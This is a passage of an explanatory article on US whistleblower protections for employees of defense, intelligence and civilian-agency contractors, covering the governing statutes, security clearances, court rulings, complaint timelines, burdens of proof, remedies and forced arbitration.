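# Whistleblower protections for employees of US defense and intelligence contractors

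## Who are contractor employees, and which whistleblower laws cover them?

The United States government buys much of its defense and intelligence work from private companies. The people these companies employ to do the work are called contractor employees. They write software for the Pentagon, repair aircraft, analyze intercepted communications and staff the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Many share an office with federal staff and do much the same job. But if they are fired for reporting fraud, they fall under a different law from civil servants, and which law applies depends on the agency that signed the contract.

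### Private jobs and federal jobs

Private employment in every US state except Montana is at will by default, which means a company may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a contract, a statute or a court-made rule forbids that reason. Statutes forbid dismissal for race or union activity, for example, and courts in many states forbid some dismissals that offend public policy, such as firing a worker who refused to commit perjury. An engineer who reports her company for overbilling the Army therefore has no general right to keep her job. She needs a specific law that covers her kind of employer, the kind of wrongdoing she reported and the person she reported it to.

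Federal employees start with more protection than contractor employees. Most career civil servants, once past a trial period, have a right to notice and reasons before they are fired and to an appeal afterward. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 bans punishing them for reporting wrongdoing, and they can take complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates such cases. The Act governs how federal officials treat federal staff, so it does not apply when a private company fires its own employee, even if the government is the company's only customer. It also excludes intelligence agency staff, for whom Congress later created separate procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) describes this history.

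"Whistleblower" has a narrower meaning in these laws than in the news. The Congressional Research Service, following Daniel Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, defines whistleblowing as reporting corruption, fraud, waste or abuse by lawful means to someone with the power to correct it. The intelligence whistleblower laws don't cover a contractor employee who gives a journalist classified proof of a crime, but they may cover one who takes the same proof to the right official. Lawyers use the term "protected disclosure" for a report that meets a statute's requirements for subject and recipient.

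Reprisal is adverse treatment that an employer imposes because of a protected disclosure. The two main contractor statutes cover anyone "discharged, demoted, or otherwise discriminated against" for that reason, so a punitive transfer can count as well as a dismissal. An employer can still dismiss a whistleblower for bad work. In intelligence cases, the Congressional Research Service explains, the protection does not apply if the agency can show that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure.

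Complaints of reprisal under those two statutes go to an inspector general, the official who audits an agency and investigates misconduct in its programs and contracts. The Defense Department and NASA each have one, and a 2010 statute created one for the intelligence community as a whole. An inspector general can lawfully receive an employee's original report and later investigate any reprisal for it. These steps are separate, so an employee who first reported a problem to a member of Congress must still bring the reprisal complaint to the inspector general.

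### Classified work and the clearance

In much defense work and nearly all intelligence work, employees also depend on the government for a security clearance, which is its decision that a particular person may have access to classified information. Officials mark such information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret because its release could damage national security. An agency starts the clearance process, investigators look into the person's background, and adjudicators make the decision. The government then keeps checking for as long as the person stays cleared. More than 100 departments and agencies take part, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

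A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to do classified work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, decides which contractors are eligible and grants the clearances. A cleared company must run a security program, which includes watching for threats from its own cleared staff. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities and estimates that the agency covers 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts. The agency's inspectors documented 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, and a facility can lose its clearance over certain weaknesses. An employer therefore has a business reason to act quickly against an employee who takes classified evidence outside approved channels, regardless of what the evidence shows.

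According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process*, contractors need a clearance to see classified material, cannot apply for one on their own, and depend on a sponsoring federal agency for the final decision. An analyst who loses her clearance can no longer lawfully read the documents she needs for her job, and her employer cannot restore her access. Unless the company has unclassified work for her, it will usually let her go, which at-will employment allows. If the law prohibited only retaliatory dismissal, she could still lose her job because an agency revoked her clearance in retaliation, which is why the intelligence statutes separately prohibit retaliatory clearance decisions.

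Contractor employees who hold a security clearance nearly always have a job that uses it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the clearance system, published the figures in its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). On 1 October 2019, 1,030,280 contractor employees were eligible for access to classified information, 533,009 at the Confidential or Secret level and 497,271 at Top Secret. Of these, 944,974 (about 92 percent) were "in access", meaning that they had passed the vetting and been briefed into classified work. The share was about 59 percent among government employees and military personnel, since the armed forces clear many people who may need access only later.

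The number of people in access rose by 77,522 that year, and contractor staff also accounted for most of the increase (65,880).

The count is old, but ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, lists the 2019 edition of the report as the most recent one open to the public. The count is also probably too low. ODNI put another 316,485 eligible people, some of them contractors, under "Other" because one of its three databases does not record who employs them. Newer totals are not broken down by employer. Lindy Kyzer, writing for ClearanceJobs from Defense Department data, gives roughly 5.5 million eligible people by early fiscal year 2026, compared with 4.2 million in the 2019 report. But she puts the number with access to classified information at only 2.2 to 2.4 million in recent years, down from 2.9 million in 2019, so the two sets of figures may not count the same records.

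A GAO audit gives another reason to treat the 2019 count as approximate. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 191 of them, or 63 percent, inaccurate or incomplete. The audit tested later data, much of it about how long vetting takes, so it does not show that the 2019 count was wrong. The evidence supports only an estimate of about a million, and likely more. That figure also leaves out everyone who works on unclassified contracts, whom the contractor whistleblower statutes also protect.

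### The statutes since 1986

Congress first protected employees of defense contractors in October 1986, when it enacted section 2409 of title 10, now 10 U.S.C. 4701. Two decades later, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the section still covered only reports of a substantial violation of law related to a contract, made to a member of Congress or an authorized official of an agency or the Justice Department. In January 2008 Congress added gross mismanagement, gross waste and dangers to public health or safety, lengthened the list of recipients, and let employees sue the contractor in federal court after completing the administrative process. A defense act of January 2013 extended the section to employees of subcontractors, protected reports made inside the company and stopped employers from having staff sign their rights away. The same act gave very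 similar protection to employees of civilian agencies' contractors, in 41 U.S.C. 4712, but only as a four-year pilot. Congress made the pilot permanent on 14 December 2016, about half a year before it would have lapsed, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. Employees of intelligence contractors gained protection last, in January 2018, when section 110 of Public Law 115-118 extended the National Security Act's ban on reprisals to them.

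The 2013 act also narrowed the defense statute by adding an exception for the intelligence community, meaning the agencies and offices listed as such in the National Security Act, and for disclosures connected with their work. The new civilian statute had the same exception from the start. The notes in the U.S. Code record no such exception in the earlier defense text. Since the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, an employee of an NSA contractor appears to have had a stronger claim under the statute's text in 2012 than in 2014.

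The best-known person in that position was Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton and leaked classified documents to the press in June 2013. He claimed that the law did not protect someone of his status who made a complaint. The Congressional Research Service says that a 1998 law, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act, gave contractors a procedure for taking serious complaints to Congress but no protection against reprisal. It adds that the presidential directive of October 2012, which first protected intelligence staff, did not mention contractors. Snowden's claim is somewhat harder to judge under the older defense statute, because the 2013 exception did not take effect until July of that year. None of these laws would have covered a leak to the press.

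Senator Claire McCaskill introduced bills to close the gap in 2015 and 2017, but neither advanced beyond the Senate Intelligence Committee. Congress finally passed such a provision in a law amending the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, four and a half years after the exception took effect. The provision also protects contractor staff from having a clearance revoked in retaliation for a lawful report.

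The 2013 changes had another limit, which has mattered less each year. They applied to contracts and task orders from July 2013 onward, and to older contracts only if a clause applying the changes was added. Agencies had to make "best efforts" to add the clause whenever they made a major change to an older contract. For some years, two people at the same company could have had different rights because they worked under contracts from different years.

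Today, the statute that covers a contractor's employee depends on which agency the contractor is working for. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, assigns section 4701 to the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard in *3.900 Scope of subpart*. Section 4712 applies to contractors of other agencies outside the intelligence community. If a consulting firm has one team at the Treasury, another at an Army depot and a third at the NSA, each team is under a different statute, and employees who change teams also change statutes. Nuclear-weapons laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, a civilian agency that hires private operators to run them, and section 4712 contains no exception for that department's contractors as such. The main statute for each of five workers is as follows.

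| Worker | Main whistleblower statute |
|---|---|
| Employee of a civilian agency's contractor | 41 U.S.C. 4712 |
| Employee of a Pentagon contractor | 10 U.S.C. 4701 |
| Employee of an NSA contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234 |
| Employee of a contractor that runs a nuclear-weapons laboratory | 41 U.S.C. 4712 |
| Federal employee outside the intelligence agencies | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 |

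## What disclosures do the two main contractor statutes protect?

Sections 4701 and 4712 are nearly identical, but the first covers contracts with the Defense Department and NASA, and the second covers contracts with other agencies. Both protect a report only if it concerns one of five kinds of wrongdoing and goes to one of seven kinds of recipient. In *Krzesni v. Wellpinit School District* (July 2026), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divided a section 4712 claim into four parts: a covered employee, a qualified recipient, a protected disclosure, and an adverse job decision made in reprisal for it. An employee must show all four to win.

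Several of the leading rulings involve schools and housing agencies that receive federal grants. They still matter to defense workers because the two statutes share their key wording, and judges apply interpretations of one to the other. For example, the Ninth Circuit based its reading of section 4712 partly on an earlier case about a linguist in Baghdad who had sued under section 4701.

### Who can claim protection

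Both statutes cover employees of contractors, subcontractors, and organizations that receive federal grants, which are payments for a public purpose such as research or housing. They also mention personal services contractors, who usually work under an agency's direct supervision but are not civil servants.

Employers have even disputed whether section 4712 protects employees of grantees. Karen Fuerst was a senior lawyer at the Atlanta Housing Authority, which gets most of its money from the Department of Housing and Urban Development. The department's inspector general told her that she was not a covered employee, and a trial judge agreed that the section protected only employees of contractors. The judge relied on the section's title, which mentions only contractors, and on definitions in an older neighboring statute. The Eleventh Circuit rejected that reading in *Karen Fuerst v. The Housing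 Authority of the City of Atlanta, Georgia* (2022) because it would leave the words "grantee" and "subgrantee" without effect. Fuerst still lost her case because of the content of her report.

A claim can also fail because of who the employer is. States have sovereign immunity, so they generally cannot be sued in federal court without their consent. Walsh (2021), in *Court Backs Texas Education Agency Over U.S. Education Dept. on Whistleblower Complaint*, reports that the Fifth Circuit ordered the dismissal of a complaint against a Texas state agency, although the Education Department had found the complaint credible and awarded damages. In *DuPage Regional Office of Education v. United States Department of Education* (2023), the Seventh Circuit rejected the same defense from a regional schools office in Illinois, chiefly because the office could not show that the state would have to pay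 a judgment against it. The same court had earlier treated Purdue University as an arm of the State of Indiana. Staff who do federal research at a state university may therefore face an immunity defense that a private company could not raise.

### The five kinds of wrongdoing

The U.S. Code lists the same kinds of wrongdoing in both statutes but ties them to different contracts and funds.

| Kind of wrongdoing | Required link under section 4701 | Required link under section 4712 |
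|---|---|---|
| Gross mismanagement | A Defense Department or NASA contract or grant | Any federal contract or grant |
| Gross waste | Defense Department or NASA funds | Federal funds |
| Abuse of authority | A Defense Department or NASA contract or grant | Any federal contract or grant |
| Violation of a law, rule or regulation | A Defense Department or NASA contract or grant, including the bidding and negotiation for a contract | Any federal contract or grant, including the bidding and negotiation for a contract |
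| Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | None | None |

If an engineer at a company that works for both the Army and the Energy Department reports that it is overbilling the Energy Department, section 4712 is the relevant statute, because the violation is not related to a Defense Department contract. Coast Guard contracts are harder to place, because section 4701 governs them but its list of subjects includes only the Defense Department and NASA. Section 4701 defines a contract as one awarded by the head of a covered agency. Section 4712 does not define the word, which could matter for agreements that are not ordinary purchases.

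Neither statute defines "gross mismanagement". The Eleventh Circuit borrowed a definition from cases about federal employees: errors so serious that reasonable people could not debate whether they were errors. Fuerst had warned an internal committee that the housing authority's new chief executive, Catherine Buell, was endangering its federal money. Buell wanted to withhold approval from a housing deal until the developer accepted worse terms. Fuerst argued that a delay could cost both parties their tax credits, make the authority miss its grant agreement's 28 March 2017 deadline, and put a $30 million grant at risk. The authority fired Fuerst on 10 March.

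The judges ruled against Fuerst because nothing had gone wrong yet. The committee had not adopted Buell's plan, the developer might have accepted the new terms, and Fuerst conceded that trying to renegotiate did no harm in itself. Section 4712, they wrote, does not let an employee "blow the whistle before the foul". By writing "gross" mismanagement, they reasoned, Congress limited protection to egregious conduct and excluded everyday disputes between managers and staff. They treated her warning as a dispute over negotiating tactics. The ruling is hard on people whose job is to foresee trouble. A lawyer who warns that a plan will breach a grant gives management its best chance to avoid the breach, but she has less protection than a lawyer who waits for it to happen.

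"Abuse of authority" is defined as an "arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority" that is inconsistent with the agency's mission or with the successful performance of a contract or grant. Because either inconsistency is enough, a manager whose arbitrary and capricious decisions are undermining a contract's performance fits the definition even if nobody can show a conflict with the agency's mission. The authority does not have to be a government official's. The Eleventh Circuit considered whether Buell, who worked for the grantee, had abused her authority, and rejected the claim only because Fuerst was guessing at how the developer would react. A boss who treats staff unfairly but does not harm the contract probably falls outside the definition.

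Violations of law are easier to report safely because they do not have to be gross or even substantial. One disclosure in the DuPage case concerned a breakfast bill of about $10,000 that the grant rules did not allow.

The violation must still relate to the contract, and the linguist in Baghdad lost her case because of that requirement. According to the complaint in the Ninth Circuit's *Sana Kappouta v. Valiant Integrated Services* (2023), a drunk co-worker shoved Kappouta at the embassy bar. State Department security officers and her employer, Valiant, pressed her to make a statement, and a manager assured her that nobody would retaliate. Valiant then decided to transfer her to Basra. She refused at first and complained to the Army, and Valiant fired her. The Pentagon's inspector general found her complaint justified and recommended that she get her job back, but the appeals judges upheld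 the dismissal of her lawsuit.

The judges held that a violation relates to a defense contract if it relates to the contract's purpose or affects the contractor's services. They found that a shove between colleagues after working hours met neither test. Kappouta pointed to clauses in Valiant's contract that required the company to prevent crime and keep a system for reporting improper conduct. The judges answered that, on her reading, the statute would protect reports of any personal dispute between contractor employees. They cited a trial court that had refused to find that persistent sexual harassment related to a contract for security services. By contrast, they cited a 2018 Fourth Circuit case in which employees had a proper claim under the statute after saying that their company was deliberately understating labor costs to win bids.

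This test is easy to apply to invoices, bids and test results, but harder to apply to misconduct that wears down a workforce. If harassment makes half the guards on an embassy contract quit, the government gets worse security. An employee who reports that effect on security probably has a better argument for protection than one who reports only the harassment.

Danger to public health or safety is the one category that needs no link to a contract, a grant or federal money. The employee must still work for a contractor or grantee, and the danger must be "substantial and specific". The statutes define neither word, and Fuerst, Sanchez (the employee in the DuPage case), Kappouta and Krzesni all relied on other categories. The Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same phrase for federal employees, so judges would probably look to cases under that act. On an ordinary reading, a report that a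 particular valve fails at its operating pressure is specific enough, while a general worry that a factory is cutting corners is too vague. This category may also protect early warnings better than the others do, because a danger exists before anyone is hurt. The judges in Fuerst's case did not decide this because she did not claim a danger to safety.

### Reasonable belief

An employee needs information that she "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing, but she does not have to prove that the wrongdoing happened. The Eleventh Circuit asks what a disinterested observer would conclude from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. The Ninth Circuit uses a similar test for section 4701 and has called it "relatively forgiving" because the belief can turn out to be wrong.

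A whistleblower's belief is not reasonable just because colleagues share it. The Eleventh Circuit added that colleagues' disagreement does not make the belief unreasonable, because they may be protecting their own jobs after just watching a whistleblower get into trouble.

In the DuPage case, the employee's belief may have been mistaken. Albert Sanchez, a budget analyst, objected that his supervisor wanted to charge a contract to the wrong federal grant. The program officer at the Education Department then cleared the arrangement, but the Seventh Circuit still described Sanchez's objection as a protected disclosure. That is modest support for employees who turn out to be wrong. The judges were deciding whether the employer had immunity and whether it had retaliated, and did not examine the disclosure closely. They sent the case back because the department's administrative judge had ignored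 evidence of Sanchez's poor work. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Hearings and Appeals (2024) then found no reprisal and denied him relief.

Some details of the test remain unsettled. In *Krzesni* the Ninth Circuit asked whether an observer "would" reasonably see evidence of misconduct, but it also quoted one of its older rulings on federal employees, which used "could". The stricter "would" hurts an employee whose evidence supports two explanations. It is also unclear whether she must sincerely believe that something is wrong. The Ninth Circuit has read similar words in a securities fraud law as requiring an actual belief as well as a reasonable one. Zuckerman Law's *Protected Whistleblowing Under NDAA Whistleblower Law* cites a contrary 2017 decision under the 2009 economic stimulus act, in which a trial judge refused to require a whistleblower to prove her state of mind. The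 second approach would better protect an employee who passes on a suspicious document before forming a view of it.

Krzesni lost because his report did not suggest, openly or by implication, that anyone had done wrong. He ran a federal education grant for a school district in Washington State. In March 2023 the district took students and staff to Hawaii without the required federal approval. Krzesni, who went with them, listed the cost of $55,011.05 in an annual report to the government and described the trip as cultural exchange and training that served the grant's goals. The district later decided not to renew his contract. The judges held that the report was not a protected disclosure. They also rejected his claim based on a rhetorical question to a supervisor about how the district had paid for the trip. His phone call with the federal grant official came too late, because the district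 had already made its decision.

The result is easy to accept on these facts because the report defended the spending, but the rule could deny protection to more deserving employees. Both statutes protect "information" that is evidence of wrongdoing, and figures can be evidence without any commentary. Because the Ninth Circuit left room for disclosures that only imply misconduct, bare figures may be enough where their meaning is obvious. An employee is still safer if she writes down what she thinks is wrong.

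### Who must receive the report

The recipients are the same in both statutes, apart from small differences of wording:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general;
- the Government Accountability Office;
- a federal employee at the relevant agency who is responsible for overseeing or managing the contract;
- an authorized official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
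- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or other employee of the company "who has the responsibility to investigate, discover, or address misconduct".

The list of recipients does not include journalists, the public, advocacy groups, trade unions or the company's competitors. Evidence that an employee gives in a court case or administrative proceeding about waste, fraud or abuse on a federal contract also counts as a disclosure. Neither statute requires an employee to try the company's own channels before going to an outside recipient.

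Inside the company, the recipient's responsibilities matter more than rank, so a junior auditor may qualify while a senior manager with no role in dealing with misconduct may not. Many employees tell their boss, who may be the person they suspect. The Atlanta Housing Authority argued that Fuerst's report could not count because she had made it only to the alleged wrongdoers. Fuerst replied that the text has no exception for alleged wrongdoers. The Eleventh Circuit left the question open because she lost on other grounds. The DuPage case does little to settle the question. Sanchez made one of his disclosures to a grant director at Illinois State University, which was not his employer, and the Seventh Circuit called it protected without asking whether the director was a listed recipient.

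Companies may also have their own views on which channels employees should use to report concerns. Law.co's *Jefferson v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2026) reproduces an August ruling on a dispute at an Air Force training center in Germany. Marseilles Jefferson, the contractor's lead cybersecurity administrator there, objected in March 2022 when an Air Force security manager wanted to exclude temporary workstations from vulnerability scan reporting. He took his concerns to the Air Force commander and his own managers, and in April he sent another email about his duty to report fraud, waste and abuse. A company manager who meant to reprimand him asked which policies the email had broken. An employee relations analyst advised the manager to tell Jefferson not to use "unauthorized channels". The company later fired Jefferson.

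Section 4701 lets an employee take a concern to a Defense Department employee responsible for overseeing the contract, regardless of the company's chain of command. Whether Jefferson's emails reached a listed recipient could depend on whether the security manager and the commander had that responsibility. The judge sent his section 4701 claim to trial, and Law.co's summary lists whether he engaged in protected activity as one of the open questions. She rejected his retaliation claim under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, because he had not identified money or property that the company had kept from the government. An employee can therefore fail under one whistleblower law and still have a case under another, and section 4701 expressly preserves rights under other laws.

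A clause in section 4712 expressly gives no right to disclose classified information beyond what other law allows. This limit affects staff at the nuclear-weapons laboratories, whom the section covers. A scientist there may report to a committee's staff, but the statute does not permit her to send classified design data to someone who lacks the clearance to receive it. Section 4701 has no such clause, but it does not grant access to classified information either.

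### An example: falsified test data

Suppose an engineer at a missile maker discovers that her team altered a test report to the Air Force to show that a guidance unit passed when it had failed. Section 4701 applies unless the work is for an intelligence agency, since both statutes exclude those agencies' contractors. The falsification qualifies as a violation of law related to the contract because the test results bear directly on the contract's purpose. Her belief is reasonable if the original data and the altered report would convince an outsider, even if an innocent explanation she could not have known about emerges later.

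She first tells the compliance manager, whose job includes investigating misconduct, so the statute protects that report. She should say explicitly that someone appears to have altered the results. If she only forwards the two data files, the company may argue, as the school district did against Krzesni, that she never alleged anything. If a supervisor had only suggested changing the numbers, the company could cite Fuerst's case and call the report premature. An actual order to falsify the data would give her a stronger claim, since the order may itself break a rule. The statute protects her for reporting the order but has no separate clause protecting a refusal to carry it out.

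The engineer's conversation with a colleague is protected if the colleague is a quality inspector whose duties include finding false results, but not if the colleague is another design engineer. Protection can therefore depend on a job description that the engineer may never have read.

An employee's letter to a congressional committee is protected, and she can send it without telling the company. The statutory text lists members of Congress and representatives of committees, which includes committee investigators. It does not list aides in a member's personal office, so an employee would do better to write to the member than to rely on a conversation with an aide.

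Neither statute protects her if she gives the same evidence to a newspaper, even if every word is true and the story leads the Air Force to ground the missile. The company can dismiss her for it unless another law forbids that. If she has also written to the committee, the letter is still protected, and the dispute is then over whether the company fired her for the letter or for the newspaper story.

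## How does a reprisal complaint proceed, and what can it win?

Suppose the company fires the missile engineer on 4 January 2027, a few weeks after she told the compliance manager about the altered test report. Before she can sue under section 4701, she has to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and the U.S. Code sets a time limit for each step from there. Section 4712 has the same time limits, but the complaint goes to the inspector general of the agency involved.

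### From complaint to courtroom

If the engineer files her complaint on 1 March 2027, and the officials use all the time the statute allows them, her case runs like this:

| Step | Time limit | Date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fires her | None | 4 January 2027 |
| She complains to the inspector general | Three years after the reprisal (4 January 2030) | 1 March 2027 |
| The inspector general dismisses the complaint or reports findings | 180 days after receiving the complaint | 28 August 2027 |
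| The agency head orders relief or denies it | 30 days after receiving the report | 27 September 2027 |
| She gains the right to sue if the agency head has issued no order | 210 days after the complaint | 27 September 2027 |
| Her right to sue ends | Two years after it began | 27 September 2029 |

*Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026), an article by the Employment Law Group, a firm that represents employees, mistakenly gives the last time limit, two years, for the first step, the complaint to the inspector general. Both statutes allow three years for that complaint.

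The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a reprisal that the statute forbids, or repeats a matter that a court or agency has already addressed in a case the employee brought. Investigators may not disclose information about the engineer unless she consents, another federal law requires it, or the investigation requires it. The last exception is broad in practice because a company can hardly answer an accusation without learning whose dismissal it concerns. When the investigation ends, the inspector general sends a report to the engineer, the company and the agency head.

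Under the statutory text, an employee can sue once the agency head denies relief or 210 days pass without an order. An early dismissal by the inspector general does not seem to be enough on its own, so an employee whose complaint is dismissed in April may have to wait until late September to sue.

The inspector general can take up to 180 more days, but only if the employee agrees. If the engineer agrees to the full extension, the report is due on 24 February 2028, and she cannot sue until 25 March unless the agency head issues an order before then. If she refuses, she can sue on the original date even if the investigators haven't finished. Waiting may still help her, because the investigators can obtain company records that she cannot and a court must admit a conclusion in her favor as evidence, but it must also admit a conclusion against her.

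If the agency head issues no order, the two-year limit on suing starts to run on day 210, even if the investigation is still open. An employee who waits for a very slow report could lose her right to sue before it arrives.

Since December 2024, section 4701 has required the agency head to notify the employee and the inspector general in writing, within the same 30 days, of the relief ordered or the denial of relief. Section 4712 has no such requirement. If the agency head orders relief, the company has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but it must obey in the meantime unless the court suspends the order.

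In a lawsuit, the judge or jury weighs the evidence afresh, without deferring to the agency, and either side can demand a jury. Inspectors general and judges have disagreed in both directions about whom the statutes protect, as in the cases of Karen Fuerst and Sana Kappouta.

Complaints about discrimination at work have produced a similar split. Zuckerman Law's *NDAA/Federal Contractor Whistleblower Protection Law Provides Robust Whistleblower Protection*, a guide by another employee-side firm, describes a January 2018 finding by the Defense Department's inspector general that the contractor Leidos had kept a subcontractor out of a follow-on contract because she had complained about a hostile work environment. The inspector general treated her complaint as protected because federal contracts contain an equal opportunity clause. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington rejected a similar argument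 under section 4712. The judge held that the main federal law against job discrimination applies to employers generally, so a breach of it does not by itself relate to a federal contract. An employee who wins before the inspector general on such a complaint may therefore still lose in court.

### Who has to prove what

Both statutes use the burden of proof in section 1221(e) of title 5, which Congress wrote for federal employees. The employee must first show that her disclosure was a contributing factor in the decision to punish her, meaning that it played some part. She must show that this is more likely than not, the ordinary standard in civil cases. Section 1221(e) lets her rely on circumstantial evidence, such as proof that the manager knew about the disclosure and fired her soon afterward.

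If she succeeds, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. This standard is stricter than "more likely than not" but less strict than the criminal standard, "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The difference matters most when an employer had mixed motives. Imagine that the engineer had also missed two deadlines, and that after hearing all the evidence a jury thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have fired her for the deadlines alone. Most retaliation laws use "but-for" causation, under which she must show that she would probably have kept her job if she had said nothing. On these odds she would lose. Under section 4701 she wins if the jury finds that the report played a part, because 60 percent is well short of clear and convincing. (Courts do not put a number on that standard.)

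Putting the heavier burden on the company makes sense because it wrote the performance reviews and knows how it treated other people who missed deadlines, while the engineer lost access to her work email the day it fired her.

The Employment Law Group describes how these rules worked in *Cody v. ManTech*, which it tried for a married couple. The couple said that ManTech had demoted and then fired them after they raised concerns about fraudulent pricing on a contract for mine-resistant vehicles. The judge told the jury to decide first whether the disclosure had contributed to the firings. Once the couple had proved that, ManTech had to show that it would have fired them anyway. The couple won, but law firms advertise their successes, so the case is little evidence of how often such complaints succeed.

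The favorable burden of proof also applies only after an employee has shown that her disclosure qualifies for protection. Fuerst, Kappouta and Krzesni all lost mainly because their disclosures did not qualify. An employer with good records can still win at the second stage with evidence of poor work, like that in Albert Sanchez's case.

### What an employee can win

An agency head who finds a reprisal can order the company to undo it, give the employee her old job back with the pay and benefits she lost, and pay her legal costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. Zuckerman Law notes that damages for emotional distress are not capped, which matters to someone who found a new job quickly but spent a year unable to sleep. A court can award the same kinds of relief.

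An employee may have a claim even if she lost no pay. In *Casias v. Raytheon*, a federal judge in Colorado let Casias go to trial over a reassignment that left his salary, benefits, title and supervisor unchanged. The reassignment cut the number of people he supervised from about 35 to two and moved him from developing and running software tests to writing test scripts. Zuckerman Law reports that a Raytheon whistleblower, apparently Casias, obtained $1 million in special damages under the defense statute. Special damages cover harm such as distress and loss of reputation, so an employer can owe a large sum for a demotion on full pay.

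Lawyers' fees for a trial can exceed the employee's award. In *Cejka v. Vectrus Systems*, another Colorado case, the employee recovered $620,105 from the jury's verdict after an adjustment for interest. The judge then awarded $2,719,225.50 in lawyers' fees in February 2019, more than four times as much. Few dismissed employees could pay such a bill. Because an employer that loses pays the fees, a lawyer can afford to take a case worth far less than the work it requires. But the lawyer has to wait years for the money and may never receive it, so this arrangement works only for cases that look strong at the start.

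One limit of section 4701 is that it provides only single back pay, while the False Claims Act provides double. If the engineer earned $120,000 a year and spent 18 months without work, her back pay would be $180,000 under section 4701 and $360,000 under the False Claims Act.

The statutes also provide little punishment. They mention exemplary damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, only for lawsuits to enforce an order the company has disobeyed. A company that fires a whistleblower and then obeys an order to rehire her pays for the harm and the legal costs, but no additional penalty. If managers expect most employees to give up, these payments may not deter them.

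Individual officials face even less risk. In December 2022 Congress added a clause that lets an agency head "consider disciplinary or corrective action" against an agency official. The clause is aimed at officials who take part in a reprisal, but it does not require anyone to punish them. The version in section 4712 adds "if appropriate". The version in section 4701 mentions only Defense Department officials, although that section also covers NASA contracts.

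The statutes do not guarantee a job or money to an employee who has proved a reprisal. An agency head who does not deny relief must take "one or more" of the listed actions, and considering discipline is one of them. The employee could ask an appeals court to review an order that gave her too little, or sue on the argument that the order amounted to a denial. The statutes do not settle whether that argument would work.

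Lawyers often combine a contractor claim with one under the False Claims Act because each has advantages the other lacks. An employee can file the False Claims Act claim in court immediately, without going to an inspector general, and doesn't have to identify a particular contract. The contractor claim has a burden of proof that is easier for the employee to meet. The Employment Law Group advises filing the False Claims Act claim first, using it to obtain the contract from the company, and adding the contractor claim once the 210 days have passed.

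That plan has a risk the firm does not discuss, because an inspector general can refuse a complaint about a matter already addressed in another proceeding that the employee started. A pending lawsuit has probably not "addressed" anything yet, but an employee would be safer complaining to the inspector general before she sues or at the same time. The False Claims Act claim can also fail alone, as Marseilles Jefferson's did.

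### Forced arbitration

Many employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, instead of a court, will decide any dispute. Arbitration is usually confidential, and the loser can rarely appeal. Both contractor statutes seem at first to rule out such agreements, since each bars any agreement or condition of employment from waiving an employee's "rights and remedies".

James Robertson tested this clause against his former employer, Intratek Computer. According to the court order in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer, Inc. et al* (Justia), he told the Veterans Affairs inspector general on 7 October 2015 that Intratek had fired him for complaining about illegal activities. He sued 31 months later, on 7 May 2018, and Intratek replied that he had signed an arbitration agreement.

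In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer*, Judge Oldham (2020) wrote for the Fifth Circuit that section 4712 does not make an arbitration agreement unenforceable. The court reversed another part of the arbitration order but left Robertson's dispute with Intratek to an arbitrator. Haynes Boone's *Arbitration in the Fifth* (2020) explains that the court started from the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly commanded otherwise. Section 4712 does not mention arbitration, and the judges took this as a sign that Congress had given no such command. They also decided that a jury trial is one way to vindicate the rights in the section and is not itself a "right" or "remedy". On that view, Robertson could bring his whole claim to an arbitrator without waiving any right or remedy.

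The opposing argument is that the subsection that forbids waivers also lets the employee sue in federal court, with a jury if she wants one. An ordinary reader would probably call that a right. According to LexBlog's *Pending SCOTUS Cert Petition* (2022), which Robertson's lawyers wrote, the executive branch agreed with them that the section prohibits forced arbitration. The Justice Department presented its position to the Supreme Court in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2022). The Court did not take the case, so the ruling still binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, though judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

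Since section 4701 has the same waiver clause and doesn't mention arbitration either, a judge who accepts the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably apply it to defense contractors. A pending bill on AI whistleblowers would ban arbitration agreements for the workers it covers.

After the ruling, an employee can still complain to the inspector general, and an agency head can still order the company to rehire her. But the inspector general's investigation matters much more if her contract has an arbitration clause, because no jury will hear her case if the investigation goes badly. The favorable burden of proof is also less certain in arbitration. The statutes apply it to investigations, agency decisions and any "judicial or administrative proceeding", and a private arbitration is arguably none of these, though an arbitrator who follows the law governing the claim would normally apply it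 anyway.

### How often complaints succeed

Published figures usually combine contractor employees with soldiers and civil servants, so they only partly show how contractor employees' complaints turn out. In fiscal year 2021 the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General received 1,680 complaints of reprisal or restriction and closed 1,676, according to Whistleblower Network News' *DoD OIG Releases FY 2021 Whistleblower Program Data*. A restriction complaint alleges that someone stopped a member of the armed forces from contacting Congress or an inspector general.

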